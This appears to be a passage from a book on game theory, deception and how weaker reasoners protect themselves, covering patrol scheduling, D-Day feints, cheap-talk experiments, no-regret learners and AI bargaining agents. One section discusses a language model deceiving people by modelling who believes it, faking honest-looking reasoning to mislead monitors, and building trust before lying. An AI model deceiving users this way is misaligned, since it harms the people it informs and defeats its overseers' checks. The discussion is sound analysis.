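PROTECT, which schedules US Coast Guard patrols, was built on quantal response. An and Tambe (2012) report that the port of Boston had used it since April 2011 and that the port of New York later adopted it. Boston began using the system a year before the MATCH experiment raised doubts about plain quantal response.

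The agencies put these systems into service, which shows that they found the schedules usable but not that the schedules prevented attacks. Attacks on any one airport or harbour are so rare that we would learn almost nothing from comparing the numbers before and after. An agency could check whether outsiders find its patrols harder to predict, or ask experts to plan mock attacks. Neither test would show how a real attacker responds, or whether a fitted model protects better than a cautious plan.

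Poaching leaves much more evidence, because poachers set many snares and rangers find some of them. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses records of past patrols to predict where poachers are likely to strike and suggests routes for rangers. According to National Geographic (2016), patrols planned with INTERCEPT, the successor to PAWS, found a dozen elephant snares in September 2016 and caught a poacher that December.

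A larger result comes from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Between mid-December 2018 and late January 2019, 24 rangers who patrolled areas picked by PAWS removed more than 1,000 snares. The sanctuary's law-enforcement adviser said this was more than twice as many as before they used the software. The rangers also found 42 chainsaws and 24 motorbikes.

These finds are good evidence that PAWS can direct rangers to snares, and each snare they remove may save an animal, but they are weaker evidence that PAWS reduces poaching. The number of snares found depends on how many snares poachers set and on where and how hard rangers search. The adviser also said that the rangers' morale rose so much that they wanted to spend more time in the field, which alone could have increased the count. A stronger test would randomly assign similar areas to PAWS or to the rangers' usual routes, keep patrol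 hours equal, and count animals as well as snares.

It is also unclear how much the rangers gained from a sophisticated model. In a separate trial without PAWS in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers recorded the locations of illegal activity and sent patrols to the areas at highest predicted risk. The University of York (2016) reports that they became more effective at detecting threats. Twelve years of earlier records had shown that poaching locations varied little from year to year. In a park like that, a good map of past snares may provide most of the benefit.

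Such records include only the snares that rangers find where they patrol, so an area that nobody patrols will look safe whether or not it is. PAWS's developers therefore added a measure of how uncertain each forecast is. In an evaluation on past records from parks in Uganda and Cambodia, planning routes with this measure increased the number of snares detected by an average of 30 percent.

### Attackers who learn

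Poaching locations may be stable because poachers rarely adapt, or only because earlier patrols gave them little reason to move. Once a program sends rangers to the areas with the most poaching, poachers have a stronger reason to go elsewhere, and the old records become less useful for predicting where they will go.

The laboratory attackers had less chance to adapt. They chose once in each game against a fixed plan, usually for a few cents or dollars. They also saw everyone's payoffs on the screen, while a real defender has to guess what an attacker wants. They had no software to help them choose. An attacker who knows the patrol probabilities could use a program to find the best target, and would then act much like the fully rational attacker in the two-target example, who gains 1.8 from the 90 percent plan.

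Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, studied adaptation with the roles reversed. Their 927 participants each started with 200 points and defended a network for 100 rounds against a program that chose whether to attack. One version of the program chose at random, one used the equilibrium probabilities, and one tracked how often the defender had chosen each option and chose the best response to those frequencies.

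| Attacking program | Best expected final score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 67 | 67 |
| Random | 250 | 156 |
| Adaptive | 396 | 132 |

A defender could guarantee 67 points, and people captured about half of the possible gain above that against the random attacker but only a fifth against the adaptive one. The adaptive attacker was the most exploitable of the three, because a defender could lead it as players had led the fictitious-play program in the market experiment by Dürsch and colleagues. Most people failed to exploit it, especially when they did not know how likely an attack was to succeed. The average score against this attacker was 163 when every payoff was certain and 107 when that likelihood was unknown.

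Moisan and Gonzalez conclude that defence programs should adapt to the attacker's actions. Adaptive programs would keep up with attackers who change their habits, but attackers could also steer the defender by supplying false data.

The two-target example shows the harm this could do. Under the 75 percent plan, both targets are worth the same to the attacker, so the quantal response model predicts that attacks will split evenly between them at any level of precision. The defender therefore can't measure precision without leaving this safe plan. Suppose the defender tries the 90 percent plan for a while to see how attackers respond, intending to return to 75 percent if they seem fully rational.

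A rational attacker can pretend to have a precision of 0.5 by attacking the first target 35 percent of the time. This earns about 1.37 per attack instead of 1.8, a loss of 0.43. If the defender is fooled and keeps the 90 percent plan, every later attack on the second target earns 1.8 instead of 1.5. After 100 attacks in disguise, the attacker needs about 142 more to recover the loss, and the defender may notice the change before then. The attacker recovers it much sooner if the later attacks are worth more, so an agency should be most suspicious of data from low-value attacks when it uses them to protect high-value targets.

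Poachers could do something similar by leaving cheap snares in one valley to draw rangers away from another. An organised gang would gain from this more easily than a lone poacher, who would pay for the decoys while other poachers shared the benefit. Terrorist attacks are usually too rare to train a program in this way, but also too rare for the defender to fit a reliable model. Attackers who act often enough to reveal their habits also have the most opportunity to mislead the defender about them.

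## Misleading messages and the D-Day deception

An attacker who misleads a patrol program with decoy attacks gives something up each time, but sending a false message can require almost no sacrifice. Before the D-Day landings of 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would cross to Calais. The Germans concentrated on defending Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

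Two things about the deception are puzzling. The Germans knew that any hint about the landing came from an enemy with good reason to lie, yet the deception seems to have influenced them. And an undefended Calais was a better place to land than an undefended Normandy, so if the Allies expected their trick to work, they could have feinted at Normandy and attacked Calais. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2001) explained both with a model that was published in the *American Economic Review* in 2003. Crawford uses D-Day as a framing example and accepts that the real history was much more complicated.

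### Why the message should be worthless

The table shows what the Allies gain from each combination. The Germans lose the same amount.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 0 | 1.4 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | 0 |

If both sides are fully rational and know it, each has to be unpredictable. The Allies attack Calais with the probability p that makes the Germans' two options equally bad. This requires 1.4p = 1 − p, so p is about 42 percent. The Germans defend Calais 58 percent of the time, and the Allies gain 0.58 on average.

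The Allies can now send a free message before both sides choose. If a threat to Calais made an attack there even slightly more likely, the Germans could use it to defend better, and the Allies would lose whatever the Germans gained. The Allies would therefore do better to send messages unrelated to their plans. In equilibrium, the message carries no information and the Germans ignore it, so the fake army fools nobody.

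Hendricks and McAfee had explained the feint differently. In their model, the attacker feints with real forces, which weakens its main attack, and the defender sees those forces only imperfectly. Some deception succeeds, but the two landing sites are identical, so the model can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and not at Normandy.

### Senders and receivers who follow rules

Crawford adds players who reason in levels. In most games a level-0 player chooses at random, but here a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes the message. The reason Crawford (2019) gives in *Deceived while Rational?* is that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first try to understand its literal meaning.

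A level-1 sender expects to be believed, so he lies. A level-1 receiver expects a lie and does the opposite of what the message suggests. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to do this and tells the truth, which a level-2 receiver believes, and so on. At every level, senders who follow these rules are either liars or truthtellers, and receivers are either believers or inverters. Liars and truthtellers both attack Calais, because they are confident of fooling the other side and victory there is worth more.

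The remaining players are sophisticated and best-respond to the whole mixture, including each other. Suppose the shares are as follows:

- Receivers: 45 percent believers, 15 percent inverters, 40 percent sophisticated
- Senders: 60 percent liars, 20 percent truthtellers, 20 percent sophisticated

With these shares, a sophisticated receiver always defends Calais, though the reason depends on who sends each message. A sophisticated sender can then choose among four plans.

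| Sender's plan | Receivers who defend the wrong place | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten Calais, attack Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |
| Threaten Normandy, attack Calais | Believers | 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63 |
| Threaten Normandy, attack Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55 |
| Threaten Calais, attack Calais | Inverters | 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21 |

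The best plan is the one the Allies used. It wins the smaller prize but wins it more often, because it also works on the sophisticated receivers. When believers outnumber inverters, the feint at Calais beats the feint at Normandy as long as

a × r_b + r_i < 1

Here a is the value of an undefended Calais, r_b is the share of believers and r_i is the share of inverters. In the example, the left side is 0.78.

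A sophisticated receiver accepts being fooled some of the time because the alternative would lose him more on average. Threats to attack Calais come equally often from truthtellers, who will attack Calais, and sophisticated senders, who will attack Normandy. After such a threat, he loses 0.5 on average if he defends Calais and 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 if he defends Normandy. So he defends Calais and is wrong half of the time. Threats to attack Normandy all come from liars, who attack Calais, so he defends Calais then too. This reasoning holds as long as sophisticated senders are less than 1.4 times as common as truthtellers.

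Being fooled in this way does him little harm. He loses 0.20 on average across all senders, compared with 0.58 if everyone were fully rational. An inverter loses 0.28 and a believer loses 1.04. The average loss across all receivers is 0.59, almost the same as in the fully rational case, because the believers' larger losses offset the other receivers' smaller ones.

If believers are three times as common as inverters and make up more than 58 percent of receivers, the sophisticated sender reverses the feint, threatening Normandy and attacking Calais. Crawford thought this less realistic. The 2019 lecture rules out any sensible equilibrium in which sophisticated senders attack Calais, the bigger prize, but the original model's conditions allow one when believers are this common.

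The sender also loses its advantage when sophisticated players are common in both roles. The only equilibrium is then again an unpredictable one, and every type earns what it would earn if everyone were fully rational.

A true message can also deceive. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Cao Cao flees from Kongming and must choose between an easy main road and the awful Huarong Road. Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a bluff, chooses that road and walks into the ambush. Crawford suggests that Kongming was reasoning at level 3 and Cao Cao at level 2.

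These stories illustrate the model but don't test it. Nobody measured what share of German commanders were believers, and the model can produce either feint depending on what share we assume.

Hide-and-seek games provide some evidence from a setting without messages. Crawford and Nagore Iriberri (2007) reanalysed experiments in which one person hides a prize in one of four boxes labelled A, B, A and A, and another person picks a box to search. In equilibrium, both players choose each box with equal probability. In the experiments, both hiders and seekers favoured the third box, and seekers favoured it more, so they found the prize more often than they would have by chance. Crawford and Iriberri propose that level-0 players are drawn to the boxes that stand out, which are B and the two at the ends. Hiders who avoid those boxes choose the third, and seekers who think one step further look there.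 The labels and positions misled the hiders, although nobody had set out to deceive them.

### Too much truth

In the D-Day game, the two sides' interests are completely opposed, but advice usually comes from someone whose interests partly overlap with the listener's. For example, Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch, publicly kept a favourable rating on an internet company whose business the bank had wanted, while disparaging the company's shares in private emails. Investors knew that such analysts had reasons to exaggerate, but a rating could still contain some information.

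Cai and Wang (2003) tested how much information survives in such cases in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. A sender saw a number, 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice was higher than the true number by a known amount. When that amount is 4, messages in equilibrium contain no information, and the receiver always chooses 5.

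The senders were more truthful than that. When they reported a 5, the true number averaged 3.25. Forty-four percent of the time it was 1, and only 5 percent of the time it was 9. A receiver who knew this would choose 3 and earn about 80 points. Receivers who chose 5 would earn about 70, whether they believed the message or ignored it. Receivers also relied on the messages more than they would in equilibrium. Cai and Wang (2006) found no sign that either side had learned to behave differently after 31 rounds.

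About three quarters of the subjects fitted one of the level-k types. But a quantal response model in which each player has correct beliefs about the other also explained the messages well, so these results alone don't show that the senders reasoned in levels.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, sought more direct evidence by recording where senders looked. The true number ran from 1 to 5, and the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number higher than the true one by 0, 1 or 2, called the bias. The table shows the correlation between the receiver's choice and the true number.

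| Bias | Correlation in the experiment | Correlation in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

With a bias of 2, the messages conveyed some true information, although theory predicts they would convey none. The receivers did not benefit from it, earning 80.6 points on average compared with 80.8 in equilibrium. To benefit, they would have needed to discount the messages correctly, and many apparently trusted them too much.

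The researchers classified 17 senders. One told the truth, four exaggerated as level 1 players and three as level 2, four played the equilibrium, four best-responded to what receivers actually did, and one fit no type. The share of sophisticated players was larger than Costa-Gomes and Crawford found in their guessing games, but the sample was small and came entirely from Caltech's pool of volunteers.

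Senders spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true number as at those for each other number. The receiver didn't know the true number, so a sender imagining the receiver's position should have divided their attention more evenly among the numbers. This suggests that senders modeled receivers incompletely, which the messages alone would not show.

Senders' pupils also widened more when their messages were further from the truth. Guilt or mental effort could have caused this. Wang and colleagues think guilt was not the only reason for honesty, because senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies.

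### What a receiver could gain from watching

Wang and colleagues then tested how well a program could work out the true number from the message and the payoff rows the sender had looked at longest. They fitted the program to two thirds of the rounds and tested it on the rest.

| | Bias 1 | Bias 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers' wrong choices | 58.5% | 77.9% |
| Program's wrong predictions | 28.9% | 37.9% |
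| Receivers' average points | 87.5 | 80.9 |
| Points from following the program | 101.7 | 98.0 |

A receiver who followed the program would therefore have earned 16 percent more with a bias of 1 and 21 percent more with a bias of 2, which would have closed about 60 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The gain comes from the messages and the direction of gaze; the calculation did not include pupil size.

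No receiver had the program, and the senders did not know that anyone might use their gaze against them. If they had known, they could have stared at the row that matched their lie. The experiment also hid the bias, so senders had to study the payoff table to work it out. In an earlier version that showed the bias on the screen, the program closed only 44 and 24 percent of the gap.

*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) repeated the experiment with Taiwanese subjects and again found excess honesty. This honesty may not last when senders compete. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private motives advised the same receiver and exaggerated more over time.

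### Exaggerating to a mixed audience

In level-k reasoning, senders exaggerate more at each level. If the truth is S and the bias is b, a level-1 sender reports S + b, expecting the receiver to believe it. A level-1 receiver subtracts b, so a level-2 sender reports S + 2b. An audience usually contains both credulous people and people who discount what they hear. *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* (Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, 2007) studies how senders respond to credulous receivers.

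A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose a share p of the audience takes every message literally, while the rest know exactly how much the sender exaggerates and subtract it. The sender can't address the groups separately, the scale has no upper limit, and the sender's loss is the square of the distance between what each listener chooses and S + b. If the usual exaggeration is x, adding a little more moves both groups up by the same amount. The sender stops when the average choice is on target:

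p × (S + x) + (1 − p) × S = S + b

which gives x = b/p.

If everyone is credulous, the sender exaggerates by b, as a level-1 sender does. If half are credulous, the sender exaggerates by 2b, and if one in ten is, by 10b. The people who discount the message always recover the truth, so only the credulous are misled, and each of them is misled more as they become rarer. A warning that makes most people more sceptical could therefore leave the remaining believers worse off.

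The sender may be worse off too. If one listener in ten is credulous, the sender's average loss is 9b², compared with b² if it could commit to telling the truth and everyone knew it. Real scales also have a maximum, and the sender cannot exaggerate beyond it. With a bias of 2, level-1 senders in the eye-tracking experiment would all report 5 when the true number was 3, 4 or 5, and even a receiver who understood this could not tell those numbers apart.

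### When the sender is a language model

A language model could resemble Crawford's sophisticated sender without long chains of reasoning. It would mainly need good estimates of how many people believe, invert or ignore its messages, which a company could make from many conversations. People reading its messages can't watch its gaze or pupils. A developer might record the model's written reasoning, but that record could mislead just as a sender's gaze could if the model was trained to make its reasoning look honest.

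A persuasive sender turns doubters into believers, whereas a sender that models its receivers takes their reactions as they are and uses them to choose its message and action. In the D-Day example, a sender that always threatens Normandy and attacks Calais gains 0.63. If better arguments turned half of the sophisticated receivers into believers, the same sender would gain 1.4 × 0.65 = 0.91 without modeling anyone. A sender that models the original population gains 0.85.

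The sender would gain more if it knew each person's type. It could lie to believers and tell inverters the truth, then attack Calais successfully in both cases. Even if sophisticated receivers knew what it was doing and played their equilibrium strategy to protect themselves, it would gain 1.4 × 0.60 + 0.58 × 0.40 = 1.07. Checking its statements for falsehoods would not reveal that it had deceived the inverters.

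An experiment could separate skill at modeling people from skill at persuading them by pairing the same language model with people who tend to believe it and people who tend to do the opposite of what it says, with money at stake on both sides. If the model can tell them apart, it should lie to the first group and tell the truth to the second. A model that is only persuasive would treat both groups the same way and do badly against the second. The experiment would also need a version where the model knew nothing about the individual, to measure how much the deception depended on that knowledge.

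The trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues comes closest to this. The version of their assistant that forecast trust better did more harm. Both versions gave the same kind of false answers, so the extra harm probably came from modeling, though the comparison is based on few teams.

The assistant had also earned trust before it began to lie. Joel Sobel described this strategy in 1985 for a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth, and so does an enemy until it can gain more from a lie than it loses by ruining its reputation. A long record of accurate answers to minor questions is therefore weak evidence that the answer to an important one is accurate. People may be especially vulnerable to this strategy when a machine uses it, since the investors in Tan and colleagues' study learned less from their losses when they believed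 their partner was an AI.

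## How a weaker reasoner can limit its losses

Someone who can't tell whether a message is a trick can still limit her losses. In the D-Day game, a receiver who ignores every message and defends each place with its equilibrium probability has the same average loss however well the sender understands her. But she gives up the chance to do as well as Crawford's sophisticated receiver. Other defences involve similar trade-offs.

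### Choosing at random

In matching pennies at $1 a round, a person who chooses heads 60 percent of the time loses an average of 20 cents a round to an opponent who knows this. If she tosses a fair coin instead, she loses nothing on average, because her past choices don't help anyone predict the next toss.

Her security level in this game, the payoff she can guarantee whatever the opponent does or knows, is zero. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the security level equals the equilibrium payoff.

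The right proportions depend on the game. *Cognitive load and mixed strategies* (Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues, 2018) used a game in which one player hides at Up or Down and the other guesses where. The hider earns nothing if the guess is right. If it is wrong, she earns 1 point for hiding at Up and 2 for hiding at Down. If she chooses Up with probability p, she averages 2(1 − p) points against a seeker who always looks Up and p against one who always looks Down. These are equal when p is two-thirds, so choosing Up two-thirds of the time guarantees her an average of 0.67 points a round. A fair coin would guarantee only 0.5, because a seeker who knew about it would always look Down.

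A hider who plays safe averages only 0.67 points, even against a bad seeker. If the seeker looked in each place half the time, a hider who always chose Down would average 1 point.

The security level is a poor guide when both sides can gain, because playing safe against a better-informed partner can leave a person with less than letting it take the larger share. In the quantity market, neither firm can guarantee itself any profit, since a rival could flood the market and drive the price to zero. Yet even a follower normally makes a profit. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting is the safe choice, but a person earns nearly twice as much by always cooperating with the strong extortionate program.

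### How well people randomise

In *Man versus Nash* (2011), Shachat, Swarthout and Wei had 60 students play 200 rounds of one of two games. After 23 rounds against another student, each unknowingly faced a program that chose at random in the equilibrium proportions. In the last 100 rounds, 41 students strayed significantly from their own equilibrium proportions. In addition, 26 students made their choices in a non-random order, and 22 of those repeated the same choice too often.

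In one of the games, both players should choose Left two-thirds of the time. Shachat and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices and estimated that in the long run players would spend over 30 percent of the time choosing only Left or only Right, which would make them fully predictable during those periods.

These habits did not lower the students' average payoffs, because a player facing a program that plays the equilibrium earns the same on average whatever she does. The experiment therefore shows how people choose when they have no incentive to be unpredictable.

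Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues told 130 students that they were playing against a computer, and that some of its strategies could be exploited while others were designed to exploit them. Each student hid from a naive program for 50 rounds and from an exploitative one for another 50.

| Program | How it searched | Students' average points | Most a hider could average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, even | Looked in each place half the time | 0.79 | 1.00 |
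| Naive, pattern | Repeated Up, Down, Down | 0.79 | 1.33 |
| Exploitative, habit | Half the time, bet on whether she would repeat after a win and switch after a loss | 0.72 | – |
| Exploitative, frequency | Half the time, countered her last four choices | 0.64 | – |

Only the last program held the students below the 0.67 they could have guaranteed themselves, and the shortfall was small. But it played to exploit them in just half of the rounds. The students hid at Down 55.5 percent of the time, though the safe share is a third. A seeker who always looked Down would have held someone who hid there that often to 0.45.

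While they played, the students also had to remember a one-digit or six-digit number. When the number had six digits, their choices were not clearly less random, and they earned about 0.03 points more per round, after adjusting for which program they faced. Duffy and colleagues suggest that students with more attention to spare experimented too much in the early rounds. Trying harder is therefore unlikely to make someone unpredictable.

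Playing against another person might help a little. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026) had nine people play 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against each other, which produced 216 sequences of moves. They scored each sequence for complexity, with higher scores for fewer repeated patterns. When people played a random program, the highest score was 84. Only six of the 216 sequences against other people beat that, and the best scored 86. But if the same nine people played the program three times each, they produced only 27 sequences against it, and the highest of 216 scores will tend to beat the highest of 27 by chance alone.

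Kim and colleagues also found that when one player countered their opponent's recent favourite move, the opponent's next moves became more evenly spread. They do not claim that the countering caused this.

The weaker reasoner can solve the problem more easily by rolling a die. In the hide-and-seek game, she can hide at Down when she rolls a five or a six and at Up otherwise. The opponent must not see the roll before choosing, and she has to follow the roll even when the results look like a pattern.

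### Learning rules and the patient seller

To find the safe proportions, a player has to know the payoffs, and a bidder in an online auction often doesn't. A learning rule can start without this knowledge and still come with a guarantee, usually stated in terms of regret:

regret = (total from the best single choice − total earned) / number of rounds

A player's regret is how much more it would have scored per round, on average, by making the best single choice every time. Under a no-regret rule, this shrinks towards zero as the rounds pass, whatever the opponent does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that any such rule has to randomise, because an opponent who could fully predict the player's next choice could make it score nothing and all the others score well.

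One common rule, exponential weights, keeps raising the probability of options that have done well. With k options, n rounds and payoffs that span a range of h, its average regret is at most

2h × √(ln k / n)

Over 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, this limit allows a total loss of up to 73 points. The students who played against the multi-predictor program of Wang, Huang and colleagues finished only about 37 wins behind. The rule would usually do better than its worst case, but in a short game with known payoffs, choosing moves by rolling a die is safer.

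A rule can have no regret and still lose badly to a patient opponent. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), Braverman, Mao and colleagues studied buyers who use "mean-based" rules, which nearly always pick the option with the best total so far. Exponential weights and several other popular rules are mean-based.

One of their examples can be worked through with 1,200 rounds and one item for sale in each. The item's value to the buyer varies at random: 25 cents in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller $300. In the first 600 rounds, the seller could instead give the item free to the buyer whenever she bids $1, then charge $1 for it in the other 600. The buyer learns the price only after bidding, and her rule uses a separate record for each value.

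| Value of the item | Gain from each free item | Loss from each item at $1 | Keeps bidding until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 25 cents | 75 cents | Round 800 |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents | Round 1,200 |
| $1 | $1 | Nothing | Round 1,200 |

The buyer keeps overpaying because bidding $1 built up such a good record while the items were free. The seller earns $200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another $200 in the last 400 rounds, when she buys half the time, for a total of $400. By offering more bid levels, the seller can take almost all of the $600 that the items are worth to the buyer.

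Braverman and colleagues also proved that one schedule works for any distribution of values, and that the seller can fix it before the first round. The seller therefore only needs to know what kind of rule the buyer uses, and doesn't need data on her or a chain of reasoning about her.

A buyer who never bids more than the item is worth to her is harder to exploit. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can still do better than a fixed price by starting high and lowering the price later, which earns $350 in the example. A rule that also compares the buyer's results with what she would have gained by bidding as if the item were worth less to her protects her more fully. When it was worth 50 cents, she would have done better to stop at round 800, as she did when it was worth 25 cents. Against a buyer who uses this rule, no seller can earn more in the long run than the best fixed price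 would.

The weakness may matter in practice. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most bidders in Bing's advertising auctions behaved much like no-regret learners, although this does not show that they used mean-based rules.

### Holding the opponent to the leader's payoff

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended these results from sales to games in general. The table is a version of the paper's main example, with the leader's payoff listed first.

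| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader commits to fixed proportions and the learner best-responds, the leader can average at most 0, its Stackelberg payoff. Against a mean-based learner, the leader does much better by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

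After the first half, Left has the best record, with 50 points against 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. Fifty rounds later, Left has lost its lead, so the learner switches to Right for the last 450 rounds, and the leader earns 2 points in each. Middle would have earned the learner 1 point in each of those rounds, but its losses from the first half keep its total below Right's until the end.

The learner finishes with 0 points, and no single choice would have earned more over the whole game, so it has no regret. Swap regret is a stricter test. For each option, it counts the extra points the learner would have earned by switching to the best replacement in every round where it chose that option, and then adds up these missed gains. Here the swap regret is 450 points, because the learner would have earned that much more by playing Middle whenever it played Right.

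Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, no opponent can average more than its Stackelberg payoff in the long run. An ordinary no-regret rule is enough when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or when the learner has only two options. Hartline describes a method that turns any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule.

The theorem limits what the stronger side can win, but it doesn't guarantee the weaker side a good result. In the quantity market, a follower still earns much less than in equilibrium. In the experiment by Dürsch and colleagues, one person used a four-round cycle to earn 62 points a round more than a steady leader would. Against a program with no swap regret, she would eventually have lost those extra points, but she could still have led the program.

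*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary for this guarantee, because for any rule without it there is some game in which an opponent can earn well above its Stackelberg payoff. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), an opponent facing a learner with low swap regret does best over a long game by playing its leader strategy in every round, so schemes like the switch from Top to Bottom no longer help it.

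If both sides use such rules, either may want to stop. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a player who drops the rule while the other keeps it can secure its Stackelberg payoff. Both players therefore have reason to keep their rules only if each already earns about its Stackelberg payoff. Two such programs in the quantity market would probably settle near the equilibrium, and either owner could then gain by committing to the leader's output.

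The protection can also take many rounds to work. Hartline gives a game in which the leader earns 1 only when the learner makes a choice that lowers its own payoff by a tiny amount, say 0.01. The leader's Stackelberg payoff is 0. But a learner whose average regret has fallen to 0.005 could still be making that choice half the time, which would give the leader 0.5 a round. Games with private information or several moves in sequence need even stronger rules.

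### Committing, withholding data and leaving

The weaker reasoner can also take the leader's role by committing to a strategy before play starts. Hartline notes that every no-regret rule can be led this way, because it learns to best-respond to an opponent who plays the same strategy in every round. The weaker reasoner has to work out a good commitment only once and doesn't need to forecast what the machine will do each round. The commitment fails if the machine doesn't adapt, like the imitating program in the market experiment, or if it has committed first.

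One simple commitment a buyer can make is to write down a maximum price before talking to a persuasive seller. This stops the seller from talking her into paying more. But a seller who finds out the maximum has good reason to charge exactly that, so the buyer should keep it to herself.

If a seller knows each time whether the item is worth 25 cents, 50 cents or $1 to the buyer, he can charge that amount and leave her no gain. A seller who knows only how often each value comes up earns the most by choosing one of those three prices and charging it every time, and all three bring in the same revenue. The buyer then gains an average of 25 cents, 12.5 cents or nothing per round, respectively, so keeping her value secret gives her a chance of a good price but doesn't guarantee one.

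Other people's choices can also reveal information about her. Suppose the values belong to different buyers, and those with the lowest value prove it in exchange for a small discount. The seller can then infer that everyone who stays silent values the item at 50 cents or more, and no longer has reason to offer them 25 cents.

Sellers may also lose when buyers hold back information. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) models a learning seller who can use buyers' data to charge them different prices. A seller who always uses the data this way has no regret but earns less than it could, apparently because buyers stop being truthful. The seller might do better if it could credibly promise not to use the data.

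Withholding data helps most when the data concern the same kind of decision the machine is trying to predict, because a person's play in other games revealed little in tests by Huang and colleagues. Withholding data does little against a machine that relies on how people behave in general, like the adversary in the reaction task.

Leaving is the simplest defence when possible. An investor in the trust game who sends nothing is safe from any trustee, but she gives up everything the two could have earned together. Her threat to leave is weak if the other side can easily replace her, as the partners of extortionate players found.

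Someone who plans to leave also needs to know when to do so. The buyer who received 600 free items could have stopped as soon as the price reached $1 and kept her whole gain. But Braverman and colleagues point out that in a real market she would not know at first whether the high price was the new norm or an anomaly.

### Letting an AI agent negotiate

People can also hand the decision to an AI agent, which narrows the gap in reasoning if the agent is as good as the other side's. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with access to an AI advisor, a coach or a delegate that bargained for them. The same language model powered all three kinds of assistant, and it outperformed people at this kind of bargaining. More participants preferred the advisor (44 percent) than the delegate (19 percent), but only groups with access to the delegate earned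 significantly more in total.

In every version, the AI's proposals created more value than the participants' own, but people with an advisor or coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals. Someone who wants the benefit of a better reasoner may therefore have to give up some control. However, this result is about the group's total value and doesn't show whether an agent protects its owner from a stronger opponent.

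Anthropic's *Project Deal* comes closer to testing that. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 to spend in a weeklong office marketplace. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell, at what price and in what style, and their agents then bargained with each other. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, but people exchanged goods based on only one. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, according to TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers*, each person had an even chance of getting the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents made deals without asking their owners for approval.

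VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents sold items for $2.68 more on average, bought them for $2.45 less and closed about two more deals each. The 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, so the stronger agent improved a typical price by a little more than a tenth. Models were assigned at random, so differences between the owners are unlikely to explain the gap.

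The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. This is not surprising, because they could see the deals their agents made but not what a better agent would have got. A losing player in rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, can see the score. The experiment was small and its participants worked for the company that makes the agents, so customers in an ordinary market might be more suspicious.

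*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated consumer markets, where buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 percent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. The difference is small on one purchase, but it would add about 2 percent to the spending of a household that bought everything this way.

Equal agents may not produce equal results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results varied substantially with the person the agent represented. Someone who finds it hard to judge an opponent may also write poor instructions for an agent.

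Another weakness of a widely sold agent is that the other side can buy a copy and practise against it. The trained adversary practised against an imitation of people, but a copy of the agent would be far more accurate than any imitation. An owner can limit the damage by giving the agent a firm maximum price and rules for when to walk away, ideally enforced by software that the agent can't override. She would need to see what other people paid for similar items to find out whether the agent bargains badly within those limits. She would need much less protection in an auction where bidding her true value is a dominant strategy, because a weak agent could submit that bid just as well as a strong one.

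## School choice and auctions that do not reward deeper reasoning

The organiser can also protect weaker reasoners by changing the rules. If the rules give every participant a dominant strategy, no one gains from modelling the others better, because each participant's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Boston's public schools adopted such a rule in 2005, after economists had studied how families strategised under the old one.

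### Three children and three schools

Families in Boston rank the schools they want. Each school has a priority order, which favours children who have a sibling there or live within walking distance, and a lottery breaks ties. Under the old rule, each school first gave its seats to the children who had listed it first, in order of priority. If it had seats left, it then considered children who had listed it second, and so on. Every assignment was final.

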